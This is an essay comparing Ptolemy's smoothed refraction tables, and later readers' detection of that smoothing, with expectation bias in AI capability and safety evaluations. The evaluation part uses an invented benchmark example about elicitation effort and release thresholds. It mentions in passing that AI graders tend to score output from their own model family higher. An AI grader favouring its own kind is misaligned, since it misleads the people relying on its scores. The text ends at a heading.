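# Ptolemy's Adjusted Refraction Tables and the Problem of Expected Results in AI Evaluation

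## Ptolemy's refraction experiment and what an AI evaluation measures

Refraction is the bending of a line of sight or a beam of light as it crosses from one transparent material into another. In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy, an astronomer and mathematician in Alexandria, measured it for air, water and glass and recorded the results in three tables in his *Optics*. These are the earliest such measurements on record, and they are good, but they are too regular to be his raw readings. Historians have long asked how and why he adjusted them.

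A similar question arises in the testing of artificial intelligence (AI). A company or institute that tests an AI system usually has an expectation of how capable or dangerous the system is. Its staff make many decisions between the first trial and the published score. Most of these decisions are defensible, but the expectation can influence each of them and so affect the score.

### The disk and the half-cylinder

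Ptolemy wrote the *Optics* after the *Almagest*, the manual of mathematical astronomy for which he is better known. The *Optics* has five books and covers refraction in the last, after direct vision and mirrors. Book V begins with a demonstration that was already old, as G. J. Toomer notes in his biographical article *Ptolemy (or Claudius Ptolemaeus)*. A coin lies in a vessel, and an observer stands where the rim just hides it. When someone pours in water, the coin comes into view, although neither the coin nor the eye has moved, because the line between them now bends at the water's surface.

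Ptolemy measured refraction with a bronze disk whose edge was marked in degrees. Historian A. Mark Smith's *Ptolemy's Search for a Law of Refraction* (1982) reconstructs the procedure for water. The disk stands upright inside a hollow glass half-cylinder, closed at both ends, and the experimenter pours in water until it covers exactly the lower half of the disk. A small marker sits at the disk's centre, on the waterline. The experimenter sets a pointer on the upper rim and sights from it through the central marker, then slides a second pointer along the submerged rim until it appears to line up with the other two. The three points are not actually in a straight line, and the degree marks show how far the second pointer is from where a straight line would put it.

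Both angles are measured from the normal, the line perpendicular to the surface, which here is the disk's vertical diameter. The angle of incidence is between the normal and the line of sight above the water, and the angle of refraction is the corresponding angle below it. When an observer looks straight down, both angles are 0° and there is no bending. Ptolemy's tables list angles of incidence from 10° to 80° in steps of 10°. According to Lehn and van der Werf's history *Atmospheric refraction* (2005), nobody before him had measured the two angles.

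Ptolemy repeated the trial with a solid half-cylinder of glass, first from air to glass and then from water to glass. A line through the centre of the disk meets the curved side of the glass at a right angle and passes straight through, so all the bending happens at the flat face. At 60° of incidence, his angles of refraction are 40.5° for air to water, 34.5° for air to glass and 49.5° for water to glass. The line of sight bends most between air and glass, the pair that differ most in density, and Ptolemy concluded that in general a greater difference in density causes a greater bend.

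Every figure in the three tables is a whole or a half degree. Smith estimates that Ptolemy could probably read angles no more finely than half a degree, which seems reasonable for a disk with marks one degree apart and a pointer seen through water.

### Rays that leave the eye

Ptolemy believed that people see by means of something that goes out from the eye. Zik and Hon (2019), in *Claudius Ptolemy (ca. AD 100 – ca. 170) and Giambattista Della Porta (ca. 1535 – 1615)*, sort the Greek theories of vision into two families. They place Ptolemy with the Pythagoreans and Euclid, and put Aristotle and the atomists, who held that something passes from the object into the eye, in the other family. Ptolemy adopted Euclid's cone of sight, formed by rays that spread from the eye in straight lines, with its point at the eye and its base on whatever the person is looking at. In Euclid's geometry, an object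 inside the cone is visible, and it looks larger or smaller according to the angle it fills at the eye.

The theory has the direction of travel backwards, but this does not affect the measurement. Light runs from the submerged pointer up through the water, past the central marker and into the eye, so in modern terms, as Smith points out, Ptolemy was measuring passage from the denser material into the rarer one. But a refracted path is the same in both directions, so light sent down along the observer's line of sight would follow the same bent line to the submerged pointer. The experimenter reads off the disk the position of two pointers when they appear to line up, and that position does not depend on the direction of travel between them. Ptolemy held that a ray bends toward the normal on entering a denser material and away from it by an equivalent amount on the way out.

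A museum in Florence has built the air-to-glass version of Ptolemy's experiment. In the reconstruction, which accompanies IMSS's *The refraction of glass* (2005), a projector replaces the eye and throws a beam of light onto the flat face of a glass half-cylinder, with a graduated bronze plate behind it. Visitors can turn a knob to change the angle of incidence and compare the result with Ptolemy's table. The comparison still works even though the beam travels in the direction that Ptolemy gave to sight. If his theory of vision misled him, it was about what kind of law to look for.

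### The sine law

The correct rule, which nobody in Ptolemy's world possessed, concerns the sines of the two angles. (In a right-angled triangle the sine of an angle is the length of the side facing it divided by the length of the longest side; it grows from 0 at 0° to 1 at 90°.) For a given pair of materials the sines stand in a fixed ratio:

sin *i* / sin *r* = *n*

Here *i* is the angle of incidence, *r* is the angle of refraction and *n* is the refractive index, a constant that is about 1.33 for air and water. If a line of sight meets the water at an angle of incidence of 60°, the sine of *i* is 0.866. Dividing by 1.33 gives 0.651, which is the sine of 40.6°. To the nearest half degree, this is 40.5°, the value in Ptolemy's table.

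The angles themselves are not in a fixed ratio. The law gives an angle in water of about 22.1° when the angle in air is 30°, and 40.6° when it is 60°, whereas a fixed ratio would give 44.2°. The difference is slight at small angles, where the sine is very nearly proportional to the angle, and an instrument that reads to half a degree will hardly show it. It grows as the line of sight tilts toward the surface.

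### A Latin version of a lost Arabic version

Ptolemy's *Optics* survives only in a Latin translation, which the admiral Eugene of Sicily made from an Arabic version in the middle of the twelfth century. The Greek original and the Arabic version are both lost. Eugene's Arabic manuscript already lacked Book I and the end of Book V, but the refraction experiments come earlier in Book V and survive. Gilberto Govi published the first modern edition in 1885 from a single manuscript. Scholars now use Albert Lejeune's critical edition of 1956, and Smith's *Ptolemy's theory of visual perception* (1996) is a complete English translation.

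About a thousand years, two translations and an unknown number of scribes separate Ptolemy's figures from the Latin ones. Numbers are the most easily corrupted part of such a text, since a copyist may notice a wrong word when the sentence stops making sense, but a wrong numeral looks like any other. Toomer relates that Ptolemy expected copyists to spoil the maps in his *Geography* and therefore listed enough coordinates for a reader to redraw them.

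There are still two reasons to trust the refraction figures. First, they make physical sense. For air to glass at 50°, Ptolemy gives 30°, and the ratio of the sines is 1.53, an ordinary value for glass. Lehn and van der Werf judge the results quite accurate by modern standards, good enough to recover the refractive indices of his materials, which careless copying would not produce. Second, the tables are so regular that a single miscopied entry would stand out. Neither check can prove who made them regular, and some reader between Ptolemy and Eugene might in principle have tidied them. Historians credit Ptolemy, and astronomers of his time did smooth their tables in similar ways, but the attribution remains an inference, and the text has only the finished tables, without the original readings.

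Ptolemy's refraction figures for water and glass must rest on observations, whatever happened to them afterwards, because they are so close to the truth and he had no rule from which anyone could have calculated 40.5° or 34.5°. Zik and Hon come close to doubting that he took readings at all in his work on mirrors, for which he used a similar bronze disk. They simulated what an observer would see in the concave mirror with the eye and the object where Ptolemy put them. For one position, he reported that the object could be seen in line with the sight, but the simulation showed a hugely magnified blur across the whole mirror. Zik and Hon conclude that he was using these mirrors to illustrate a theory, not to test it. He could have written down the mirror results without looking, because he already knew that a ray leaves at the same angle at which it arrives.

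### From a task to a score

An AI evaluation also begins with an observation of what a system does when given a problem, and ends with a number. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such tests down into their parts. The following example illustrates these parts with invented figures.

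Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model, a system that reads and writes text, can find security flaws in computer programs. She collects 200 small programs, each with one flaw that she already knows about. The model must read each program and produce an input that crashes it. The programs and the scoring rule make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. She records the exact version of the model. She puts each program in a standard written instruction, the prompt, gives the model a tool for running code, limits how much text it may generate, and allows it one attempt. A script then feeds the model's answer to the program and records a success if the program crashes. The model succeeds on 84 of the 200 programs, so its score is 42%.

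Carro and colleagues warn evaluators against confusing the quality they care about with the formula they use as a proxy for it. In the example, the evaluator cares about skill at finding flaws but counts crashes, so a model that crashed a program by some accident she had not foreseen would still get the point. A crash is easy to recognise, but if the task were to write a clear report on the flaw, a person or a second AI model would have to grade the answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, since such graders tend to give higher scores to output like their own.

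A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can or would cause harm. The 42% result becomes part of one when someone uses it to judge whether the model could help a criminal break into computers. To test separately whether the model would help, an evaluator might pose as a criminal and ask it. Evaluators often compare the result of a safety evaluation with a threshold, a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires some action. Suppose the developer has promised to add extra protections before releasing any model that solves at least half of the programs. This model solved 42%, so the developer may release it without them.

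Now the evaluator gives the same model five attempts at each program and a larger allowance of text, and it solves 112 of them, or 56%, which puts it over the threshold. The evaluator has changed only the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time used to bring out a model's best performance. Both scores are correct, but each measures the model together with a particular set-up, which is why Carro and colleagues list the tools, settings and budget among what an evaluator has to specify. The 56% is the better guide for a decision about safety, because a determined attacker would not stop at one attempt. But someone has to decide how much effort is enough, and that person may well know which answer the developer wants.

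### Expectation bias

Expectation bias is the drift of a measured result toward what the measurer expected or wanted, with or without intent. Random error, by contrast, pushes readings up as often as down. With 200 programs and a true success rate of 42%, luck in the choice of programs alone would typically move the score by three or four percentage points either way. Using more programs reduces that scatter, but it doesn't remove the bias introduced when an evaluator keeps raising the number of attempts until the score looks right to her.

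Honest mistakes can also bias results. If the zero mark on a bronze disk is one degree off, every reading is off in the same direction, and a faulty scoring script may mark every correct answer that arrives late as wrong. But these errors would be the same if the person running the test had expected the opposite result.

Fraud is harder to separate from expectation bias, because a forger usually forges the expected answer. A forger knowingly presents invented or altered values as genuine observations, while expectation bias can occur without deceit. Ptolemy's astronomy contains a disputed case. In the *Almagest* he reported observations of equinoxes and a solstice that confirmed the length of the year found by the astronomer Hipparchus in the second century BC. That year is about six and a half minutes too long. Over the roughly 280 years between the two men, the excess adds up to more than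 a day, and Ptolemy's dates are in fact wrong by about a day, a gross error even for his time. Some modern commentators, including the French astronomer Delambre, concluded that he had forged the observations to agree with Hipparchus. Toomer finds this implausible. He thinks Ptolemy probably knew the value he ought to get and selected the real observations that came nearest to it. Ptolemy had a respectable motive, since Hipparchus's theory of the sun and moon fitted the eclipse records well and he would not have wanted to disturb it.

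On Toomer's account, every number Ptolemy published could be a true report of something he observed, and the result would still be biased. The account is hard to test because Ptolemy left no record of any observations he may have set aside. For the refraction tables, by contrast, Smith argues that Ptolemy deliberately changed the values themselves.

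## How the readings were adjusted

The evidence that Ptolemy changed his values is arithmetic. The table below compares his angles for refraction from air to water with those Smith calculated from the sine law, using a refractive index of 1.33 and rounding to the nearest half degree. A first difference is the step from one angle to the next, starting from 0° for a line of sight straight down. A second difference here is the amount by which each step is smaller than the one before.

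| Angle in air | Ptolemy's angle in water | First difference | Second difference | Sine-law angle in water | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8° | 8 | | 7.5° | 7.5 | |
| 20° | 15.5° | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15° | 7.5 | 0 |
| 30° | 22.5° | 7 | 0.5 | 22° | 7 | 0.5 |
| 40° | 29° | 6.5 | 0.5 | 29° | 7 | 0 |
| 50° | 35° | 6 | 0.5 | 35° | 6 | 1 |
| 60° | 40.5° | 5.5 | 0.5 | 40.5° | 5.5 | 0.5 |
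| 70° | 45.5° | 5 | 0.5 | 45° | 4.5 | 1 |
| 80° | 50° | 4.5 | 0.5 | 47.5° | 2.5 | 2 |

Ptolemy's second differences are all 0.5°. Those of the rounded sine-law angles are 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 1 and 2, so a perfect observer with this disk would have written down an uneven column. Rounding causes some of the unevenness, but the sharp drop at the end is physical. As the line of sight tilts toward the surface, the angle in the water levels off, and it never exceeds about 49°. Ptolemy's 50° is therefore an angle that no line of sight entering water from air can have. (The last sine-law entry is a close call. The law gives 47.6° for an index of 1.333 and 47.8° for 1.330, which would round to 48° and make the final second difference 1.5.)

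Ptolemy himself gave only the angles. Govi, the first modern editor, added the differences, although Johannes Kepler had noticed the regularity in the seventeenth century. It runs through the other two tables as well:

| Angle of incidence | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air to glass | 7° | 13.5° | 19.5° | 25° | 30° | 34.5° | 38.5° | 42° |
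| Water to glass | 9.5° | 18.5° | 27° | 35° | 42.5° | 49.5° | 56° | 62° |

From air to glass the steps shrink from 7° to 3.5°, and from water to glass from 9.5° to 6°, in both cases by half a degree at a time. Anyone who knows the first entry of a table can therefore write out the rest. The air-to-water angles also exceed the air-to-glass angles by exactly 1°, 2°, 3° and so on up to 8°.

A short formula covers each table. Let *n* be the number of ten-degree steps, so that *n* = *i*/10. If every step in the water table were 8°, the angle of refraction would be 8*n*. But the second step falls short of 8° by 0.5°, the third by 1° and the fourth by 1.5°, and after *n* steps these shortfalls add up to 0.5 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Smith's formula subtracts them:

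*r* = 8*n* − 0.5 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

At 70°, for example, *n* is 7, and the formula gives 56 − 10.5 = 45.5, as in the table. Govi had found another way of writing the same thing:

*r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*²

Multiplying out Smith's version and replacing *n* with *i*/10 gives Govi's. The 8 in Smith's version and the 0.825 in Govi's become 7 and 0.725 for air to glass, and 9.5 and 0.975 for water to glass. The term in *i*² makes the formula a quadratic, so its graph is a parabola, as it is for any series with constant second differences.

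Thomas Heath, in *From Aristarchus to Diophantus* (1921), held that Ptolemy had calculated his tables from an equation of Govi's form, and called it the first recorded attempt to state a law of refraction. But no such equation appears in the *Optics*. Smith objects that Govi's formula is too far removed from the figures for Ptolemy to have noticed it there. He prefers his own version because its parts, a steady advance of 8° and a steady loss of half a degree, are visible in the table.

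### From equal angles to a fixed proportion

Smith's explanation of the tables begins with mirrors. Greek mathematical astronomers tried to "save the appearances", which meant showing that irregular phenomena result from something simple and uniform. They explained the backward loops of the planets, for example, by combining uniform circular motions. Smith argues that Greek optics had the same aim and used the straight visual ray where astronomy used the circle. Ptolemy's *Optics* covers direct vision, reflection and refraction in that order, from the easiest case to the hardest.

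Nearly a century before Ptolemy, Hero of Alexandria had proved that if a ray takes the shortest path from the eye to the mirror and on to the object, it must meet and leave the mirror at equal angles. One way to see this is to imagine a copy of the object as far behind the mirror as the object is in front. Any path from the eye to a point on the mirror and on to the object is as long as the path through that point to the copy. The shortest path to the copy is a straight line, which crosses the mirror at the point where the two angles are equal. Reflection was thus a complicated form of direct vision, and Smith thinks Ptolemy expected refraction to be a complicated form of reflection.

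Ptolemy gave reasons for comparing the two. In both, a ray strikes a surface and leaves along a new path that lies in the same plane. In both, the image appears where the observer's line of sight, extended, meets the perpendicular from the object to the surface. He added that the angles in refraction are not equal but, in the translation that Smith uses, "do have a definite quantitative relationship". Smith warns that the Latin is more cryptic than this. The simplest relationship that includes equality as a special case is a constant proportion:

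*i* : *r* = *i*₁ : *r*₁

Here *i*₁ and *r*₁ are any other pair of angles for the same two materials. In a mirror the ratio is always 1 to 1. For air and water it would be some other fixed number, and the experiment would only be needed to measure it. According to Smith, Ptolemy had used his disk with mirrors in the same way, to demonstrate a law that Hero had already proved.

The readings showed that the proportion was wrong. If 10° in air corresponds to 8° in water, then 80° should correspond to 64°, but Ptolemy's table has 50°. He could read his disk to half a degree, so he could not have missed a gap of 14°. His actual reading must have been below 50° if he took it with any care.

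On Smith's account, Ptolemy kept the proportion as an ideal from which the angles depart in an orderly way, much as he treated a planet's uneven motion as the product of even ones. Smith notes that a point moving steadily round a circle seems to slow down when watched from a suitable place off the centre, and that this nearly reproduces the water table. To make the departure perfectly orderly, however, Ptolemy had to alter some of the readings. Compared with the rounded sine-law values, three of his eight angles are right (those at 40°, 50° and 60°), four are half a degree too high (those at 10°, 20°, 30° and 70°), and the one at 80° is 2.5° too high.

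If Smith is right, Ptolemy gave up his initial expectation of a fixed ratio between the angles when the readings contradicted it, but the more general belief that the angles must follow some simple rule still shaped the finished table. No reading on his disk could plainly contradict that belief.

### The law that Ptolemy did not state

Ptolemy never stated the rule he had built into his tables. At the end of his experiments he said only that the angles are not proportional. When a ray passes into a denser material, the ratio of the angle of incidence to the angle of refraction is greater for larger angles of incidence. In the water table it rises from 1.25 at 10° to 1.6 at 80°. This is consistent with the sine law, but it isn't enough to calculate how far a given ray will bend. Some historians have passed over the statement because it seems too weak for a scientist of Ptolemy's ability to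 have meant as a law. Smith takes it seriously because it compares the two angles, and Ptolemy had been looking for an answer in that form.

He could hardly have put the quadratic into that form. Greek mathematicians expressed a law as a proportion, and a proportion compares magnitudes of the same kind, lengths with lengths or areas with areas. In their terms *n* is a length and *n*² is an area, so *n*² − *n* means taking a length away from an area, which is nonsense. Ptolemy would then have had to halve this meaningless quantity, multiply it by half a degree, add it to the angle of refraction and set the total in a fixed ratio to the angle of incidence. In algebra this is a single line:

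*i* : (*r* + 0.5 · *n*(*n* − 1)/2) = 10 : 8

The argument explains why Ptolemy did not write the rule as a proportion, but it doesn't fully explain his silence about it. He could have said that each step is half a degree shorter than the last without any theory of proportion. Smith would presumably answer that such a remark describes a column of figures and is not the law Ptolemy wanted. But Ptolemy's silence fits equally well with a less ambitious reading, that the half-degree pattern was only a convenient way to fill out a table.

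The sine law was out of Ptolemy's reach for a different reason. He was looking for a relation between the angles themselves and had no reason to try some other quantity that depends on them. He did have the mathematics for it, since the *Almagest* contains a table of chords that can be used as a table of sines. Hero's principle would not have led him to the law either, because a refracted ray takes the quickest path between two points, not the shortest, as Pierre de Fermat showed in the seventeenth century. To see this, one has to think of the ray as something that travels at different speeds in different materials, whereas Ptolemy, in Smith's view, thought of it as a line in space.

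### Error, smoothing and Babylonian arithmetic

Sighting error is the most innocent alternative to deliberate adjustment, but it fits the readings poorly. Ptolemy must have misread the pointer now and then as he lined it up through water. Random mistakes would fall on both sides of the true value, though, and none of his water angles is below the rounded sine-law value. They would also have made the steps more uneven.

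A constant fault in the apparatus is harder to dismiss. If the water stood slightly above or below the centre of the disk, the error would grow as the line of sight flattened, which might explain a bad reading at 80°. But it would be odd for this fault always to put the pointer on exactly the half degree that continued the series. The air-to-glass table has the same regularity, and that trial did not depend on a water level. Smith concludes that the adjustments were deliberate, and his case for this is very strong.

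It is less clear how many readings Ptolemy took. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, the historian of mathematics Carl Boyer suspects that less experiment went into the water table than its admirers had supposed, although he grants that the value at 60° agrees remarkably well with experience. The whole table could have come from just two good readings, 29° at 40° and 40.5° at 60°. These determine both constants in Govi's formula, which then gives the other six entries, including the correct 35° at 50° and the impossible 50° at 80°.

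But Ptolemy must have measured something for each pair of materials. The Physics Hypertextbook's *Refraction* fits the sine law to each table and obtains refractive indices of 1.323 for air to water, 1.517 for air to glass and 1.152 for water to glass. These are all within 1% of the modern values of 1.333, 1.523 and 1.143, if his glass resembled today's crown glass. However, the small deviations from the sine law form the same S-shaped pattern in all three tables, and a parabola passes through every point exactly. The Physics Hypertextbook concludes that the data are "both real and fake at the same time". The close fit to the sine law does not show that Ptolemy took all twenty-four readings.

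Ordinary smoothing is a more serious rival to Smith's account, because the two differ only on why Ptolemy adjusted the readings. On this view, he had some rough readings, wanted a tidy table and chose the simplest series that ran close to them. He need not have expected a fixed proportion. The numbers would be the same on either account, so they can't be used to choose between them. The water table's neat split into an ideal advance of 8° and a steady loss doesn't support Smith either, since every quadratic series that starts from zero splits in the same way. Smith's case for the expected proportion rests on what Ptolemy wrote about reflection and refraction, on Hero's proof, and on the form of the weak law at the end. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it is considerably weaker than the evidence that somebody smoothed the figures.

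Smith also provides evidence for another reading. Citing Otto Neugebauer's work on ancient astronomy, he places the constant second differences in the Babylonian tradition of astronomical tables. Ptolemy had access to Babylonian material, since he cites a Babylonian observation of Saturn from 229 BC in the *Almagest*. If he was used to tables that advance by regular differences, he may have used one here out of habit and seen no need to comment on it.

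Habit would explain the form of the tables, and the limits of the disk would explain why all three have the same second difference. If Ptolemy had decided to write only whole and half degrees and to make each step smaller than the last by a fixed amount, the smallest amount available to him would have been 0.5°. The next was 1°, which, with a first entry of 8°, would have brought the water table to only 36° at 80° of incidence, far too low. He would have had no real choice, so the fact that the half degree recurs in three different pairs of materials need not mean that he had found, or thought he had found, a constant of nature.

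None of this rules out Smith's thesis. Ptolemy may have expected a proportion, found that the readings didn't fit it, and fallen back on a familiar kind of table to organize them.

### From air to glass by way of water

The three tables can also be compared with one another. Suppose that a flat layer of water lies on a flat slab of glass, and a line of sight passes from air through the water into the glass. Write *w* for the angle in the water and *g* for the angle in the glass. The sine law then gives

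sin *i* = *n*(water) · sin *w* = *n*(glass) · sin *g*

When light passes from air through a layer of water into glass, its angle in the glass is the same as if the water were not there. Using Ptolemy's air-to-water and water-to-glass tables one after the other should therefore give the same results as his air-to-glass table.

They do not. For an angle of 30° in air, the first table gives 22.5° in water. The water-to-glass table has no entry for 22.5°, but its formula gives 0.975 × 22.5 − 0.0025 × 22.5², or about 20.7°. Ptolemy's direct value from air to glass is 19.5°. The other angles behave in the same way:

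| Angle in air | Angle in water | Angle in glass by way of water | Ptolemy's angle from air to glass | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8° | 7.6° | 7° | 0.6° |
| 20° | 15.5° | 14.5° | 13.5° | 1.0° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 20.7° | 19.5° | 1.2° |
| 40° | 29° | 26.2° | 25° | 1.2° |
| 50° | 35° | 31.1° | 30° | 1.1° |
| 60° | 40.5° | 35.4° | 34.5° | 0.9° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 39.2° | 38.5° | 0.7° |
| 80° | 50° | 42.5° | 42° | 0.5° |

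The route through water always gives the larger angle. If Ptolemy had only rounded correct readings to the nearest half degree, rounding could explain an excess of at most about 0.7°, but the excess is larger than that from 20° to 60°. Errors of a full half degree in each table could produce it if they all acted to increase the excess.

The comparison assumes that Ptolemy used the same glass in both experiments. He could have used a different piece, but it would need an unusually low refractive index. The chain gives 20.7° at 30° of incidence, which implies an index of about 1.42, compared with about 1.5 for ordinary glass.

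The conflict comes partly from the kind of rule the tables follow, so better readings would not have removed it entirely. Substituting one quadratic into another produces terms in *i*³ and *i*⁴, so the result is not quadratic. Even if constant second differences had been exactly right for air to water and for water to glass, they would have been wrong for air to glass. The sine law doesn't have this problem, because the product of two fixed ratios is also a fixed ratio.

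### Fraud and ancient standards

People have long asked whether Ptolemy was dishonest in his astronomy. In *The Crime of Claudius Ptolemy* (1977), the American physicist Robert Newton argued that Ptolemy had calculated from theory many of the observations he claimed to have made, and called him the most successful fraud in the history of science. In his 1980 reply, *Was Ptolemy a Fraud?*, the astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich answered no. He suggested that Ptolemy had more observations than he published and picked those that agreed best with his theory. Gingerich considered the *Almagest* a work of theory with illustrative data, and thought it was a mistake to read it as a modern research report.

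Later work has supported each side on some points. The historian Alexander Jones re-examined several of the cases in a chapter of Buchwald and Franklin's collection *Wrong for the Right Reasons* (2005). He considers it inescapable that Ptolemy fabricated his equinox observations, which are about a day late. Ptolemy said that he made them with an instrument that measures the sun's shadow at noon, yet he reported them to the hour, and each matches the time one would get by counting forward from an observation by Hipparchus using Hipparchus's value for the length of the year. A misaligned instrument would have made the equinox early in one season and late in the other, but Ptolemy's are late in both. Selection from a larger set of real observations could hardly explain them either, since the chosen ones would all have to agree with the calculation to the hour and be wrong by about a day.

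Jones's findings on the planets are more favorable to Gingerich. In *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest* (2020), he notes that Ptolemy placed the far points of the orbits of Mars and Saturn correctly to within half a degree, although he had adjusted the observations he gave as support. Jones guesses that Ptolemy got these positions by selecting or averaging the results of several sets of observations. If so, Ptolemy had done honest work and then replaced it with a neater demonstration.

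Buchwald and Franklin might not call that fraud. In their introduction, they distinguish deliberate attempts to mislead from tidying that makes a difficult result easier to follow. Their example is Heinrich Hertz, who discovered electric waves in the 1880s. His published account made his path to the discovery look straighter than his laboratory notebook shows it was. Buchwald and Franklin regard this as good teaching, though they admit that readers today might criticise him severely. Ptolemy's refraction tables are a harder case because he altered the measurements themselves.

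Ptolemy could also be open about such adjustments. In the *Geography*, he estimated the distance from the western edge of the known world to the eastern, and he evidently wanted the result to be 180°, half the circumference of the globe. To get it, he treated two sea voyages as equal because his sources described one as twenty days plus "some" more and the other as twenty days plus "many" more. He prefaced this step by saying he did not want anyone to suspect him of choosing his distances to "fit some predetermined amount". Jones thinks Ptolemy meant the reader to notice the trick. According to Jones, Ptolemy generally tended to clean up results and adjust numbers to fit round figures or mathematical patterns, which fairly describes what he did in the *Optics*.

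The customs of the time were certainly looser than ours. Sheynin (2017), in *Theory of Probability*, writes that ancient astronomers treated observations as they saw fit, and that observations remained private property until Tycho Brahe in the sixteenth century. Still, Jones reports that within a few decades of Ptolemy's lifetime, a critic named Artemidorus hinted that one of Ptolemy's instruments was too small to support some of his claims about the moon.

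Ptolemy's own rules, which Jones has collected, are a better measure. In the *Harmonics*, his book on musical intervals, Ptolemy wrote that an inquiry should begin with rough perceptions, use reason to build a theory and design better observations, and alternate between the two until theory and observation agree as closely as the senses allow. In the *Almagest* he required a model to fit nearly all the phenomena, and he preferred a simpler model only if no significant observations contradicted it. When the planets' north-south motions seemed to require an extremely complicated model, he accepted the complication. He also marked inexact figures as such. *Approximate Results and Recursive Algorithms in Ptolemy's Astronomy* discusses the many deductions in the *Almagest* that carry the word "approximately".

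Jones shows that Ptolemy sometimes broke these rules by making statements that Jones calls pseudoempirical. Such a statement describes something observable, but the effect is too small for any ancient observer to have confirmed or refuted, and Ptolemy almost certainly knew it. In the *Harmonics*, for example, he argued against a rival school that nobody could reliably judge by ear an interval as small as 129 to 128. Later in the same work he asked the reader to tune two strings and notice that one sounds a little sharper than the other. By his own theory the interval between them is 5120 to 5103, or about 301 to 300, less than half the size of the one he had declared too small to judge.

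Ptolemy also rejected one of the possible models of the sun's motion because, he said, the phenomena agreed with a different one. Jones calculates that the two models' predictions of the sun's position never differ by more than 6 minutes of arc (a tenth of a degree), a difference much too small for Ptolemy to measure.

Jones thinks that Ptolemy was confident of the answer in these cases on other grounds, such as simplicity or analogy, and was not trying to prop up theories he doubted. Ptolemy regarded astronomy and harmonics as branches of mathematics, so their conclusions had to be exact and also had to come from the senses. When the senses were not precise enough, he supplied the observation that people would make if their senses were sharp enough.

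Jones remarks that he knows of no pseudoempirical claims in the *Optics*, and the refraction tables do not seem to be an exception. Most of the adjustments are small enough for Ptolemy to defend by his own rules. If he could not read the disk more finely than half a degree, moving a value by half a degree to get a simpler series did not contradict anything significant in the observations.

That defence does not cover the 80° entry for air to water, which is out by four or five times the limit of the disk. Perhaps Ptolemy never took that reading, since at 80° the line of sight nearly skims the water, and extended the series instead. But his readers could check this entry, unlike the tuning of the strings or the speed of the sun. He had described the apparatus, and anyone who built it and set the upper pointer at 80° would have found the lower one more than two marks from the position given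 in the table.

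## How adjusted data are detected

Ptolemy's most influential readers did not make that check. Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote the leading medieval work on optics in Cairo in the early eleventh century, designed an improved version of the disk, but Lehn and van der Werf found that he recorded no measurements made with it. The tables continued to circulate. More than fourteen centuries after Ptolemy, Johannes Kepler and Thomas Harriot separately found fault with them, Kepler by noticing a suspicious pattern in the numbers and Harriot by measuring the angles again.

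### Witelo and the thirty-minute steps

Both men attributed the tables to Witelo, a scholar from Silesia. In the 1270s he wrote the *Perspectiva*, an enormous optics textbook that universities still used in Kepler's day. It contains tables of refraction for air, water and glass, which Witelo claimed to have measured with an instrument he described but actually copied from Ptolemy. According to Lehn and van der Werf, he changed one number. For 10° in air, he gave 7°45′ in water where Ptolemy had 8° (a minute, written ′, is a sixtieth of a degree). The new value is closer to the true one, about 7.5°, but Witelo could have got it without measuring, since it is exactly half of the next entry, 15°30′.

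The biographical article *Witelo* rejects his claim to have measured anything. Besides the copying and the regular half-degree progression, it cites a second set of figures, which Witelo added himself, for light leaving the denser material. He could have got these by reading Ptolemy's table backwards, since a ray that goes from 80° in air to 50° in water would also go from 50° in water to 80° in air. Instead he seems to have added the bending listed for the same angle of incidence. A ray at 80° in air bends by 30° on entering water, so his ray at 80° in water comes out at 110°.

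These angles are measured from the normal, so anything above 90° points back down into the water that the ray has supposedly left. When a ray meets the surface from below at more than about 49°, the surface reflects all of it. Witelo therefore cannot have measured an angle of 110°, and historians treat the reverse table as a botched calculation. Lehn and van der Werf add that Ibn al-Haytham, Witelo's main source, had clearly explained that a ray follows the same path in both directions.

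Kepler published a study of refraction in 1604, in a book whose title means "additions to Witelo". He worked with the bending, which is the angle in air minus the angle in water. In Witelo's table, the bending grows by 3° between 20° and 30° of incidence, then by 3.5°, 4°, 4.5°, 5° and 5.5° over the next five 10° steps. Kepler saw that each increase was 0.5° larger than the last and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his observations to fit this pattern.

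Kepler was right that the table had been adjusted, but he blamed the wrong person. Ptolemy's *Optics* existed in manuscript, and Smith describes it as fairly well known through the Renaissance, but Putland (2026) points out in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the cathetus rule in ancient and modern optics* that Kepler did not have access to it. Kepler therefore accused Witelo of tampering with his readings, although Witelo had none. A pattern in a table can show that somebody adjusted it, but identifying who did so takes other evidence, such as an earlier copy.

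Kepler did not need to know the sine law to make his discovery. Excessive regularity reveals that Ptolemy's tables were adjusted, since his instrument could not have produced such regular results even if refraction had followed a quadratic rule. A regular series is not suspicious in itself. A falling stone covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal times, which is also a series with a constant difference, and Harriot used it correctly in his work on projectiles.

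Kepler then tried to find the right rule himself. Linnik (1973), in *Kepler's works in optics*, describes how he drew the two angles from two points on a line and hoped that the places where the rays crossed would lie on a hyperbola, then tried an ellipse, and gave up on both. The rule he settled on makes the bending proportional to the angle of incidence and also to the secant of the angle of refraction (the secant is 1 divided by the cosine, and it grows faster and faster as the angle increases):

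*i* − *r* = *k* · *i* · sec *r*

Historians have argued over how to read Kepler's wording, but this version reproduces his figures for water. Raynaud (2026), in *Descartes and the law of refraction*, prints the table in which Kepler set the results of his rule beside Witelo's, and finds that the best value of *k* is 0.2411. This value makes the rule agree exactly with Witelo at 80°, where the two columns agree to the minute. So Kepler fitted his rule to the worst entry in Witelo's table, even though he knew that somebody had altered the table.

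He also counted the regular progression of its values in his rule's favour, although he was suspicious of the same regularity in Witelo's series.

### Harriot measures again

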